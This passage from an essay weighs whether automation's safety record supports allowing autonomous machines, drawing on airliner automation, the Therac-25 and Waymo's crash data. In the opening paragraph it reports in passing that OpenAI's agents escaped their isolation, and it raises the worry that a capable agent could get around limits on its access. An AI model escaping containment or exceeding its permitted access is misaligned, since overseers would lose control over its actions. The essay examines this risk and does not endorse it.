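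The claim about legal responsibility holds for technology, computation and automation. The claim about control also holds, at least for bicycles, spreadsheets and cameras. The claim about reach is more reliable for ordinary automation than for autonomous machines, because a fence contains a welding robot, whereas OpenAI's agents got out of their isolation. The claim that machines can prevent harm is true even of airbags, which choose nothing, but comparing a machine with a fixed program makes sense only if the machine selects among actions. The argument is therefore convincing for a driverless taxi, but much less so for a highly capable agent that might get around the limits on its access.

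### Does automation's safety record carry over?

A simpler argument against a ban is that automation has usually improved safety, so autonomy will too. There is something in this. Auto-GCAS has saved pilots who were unconscious, and flying has become far safer over the decades in which airliners became more automated, although better engines and training also helped. The argument has three premises, and the third usually goes unstated:

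1. Automation has usually made the tasks it took over safer.
2. It did so partly because machines react quickly and do not get tired.
3. It also did so because engineers could test the machine's responses before anyone relied on them.

| Premise | Technology | Computation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Has usually made tasks safer | Mixed: seat belts, but also explosives | Mixed: the Therac-25 lost its interlocks to software | Too little evidence in most fields |
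| 2. Fast and tireless | Not in general: a hammer is neither | True of computers | True |
| 3. Responses testable beforehand | Usually true | True of small programs | Only for a sample of situations |

Autonomous machines share the speed and tirelessness of automated ones, but they cannot be tested as completely, because engineers cannot design a city street or the internet around them as they can design a factory around a welding robot. The record also makes automation look somewhat better than it was, because operators withdrew or repaired many of the systems that failed.

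Evidence about a particular autonomous machine is more useful than the general argument. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had been in far fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been on comparable roads. The researchers work for the company, but the distance is large enough for the result to be taken seriously. The result applies only to those cars in the cities where they drove. Assessing an AI agent with a company's passwords would require a separate record, collected at a scale where the agent's mistakes were still tolerable.
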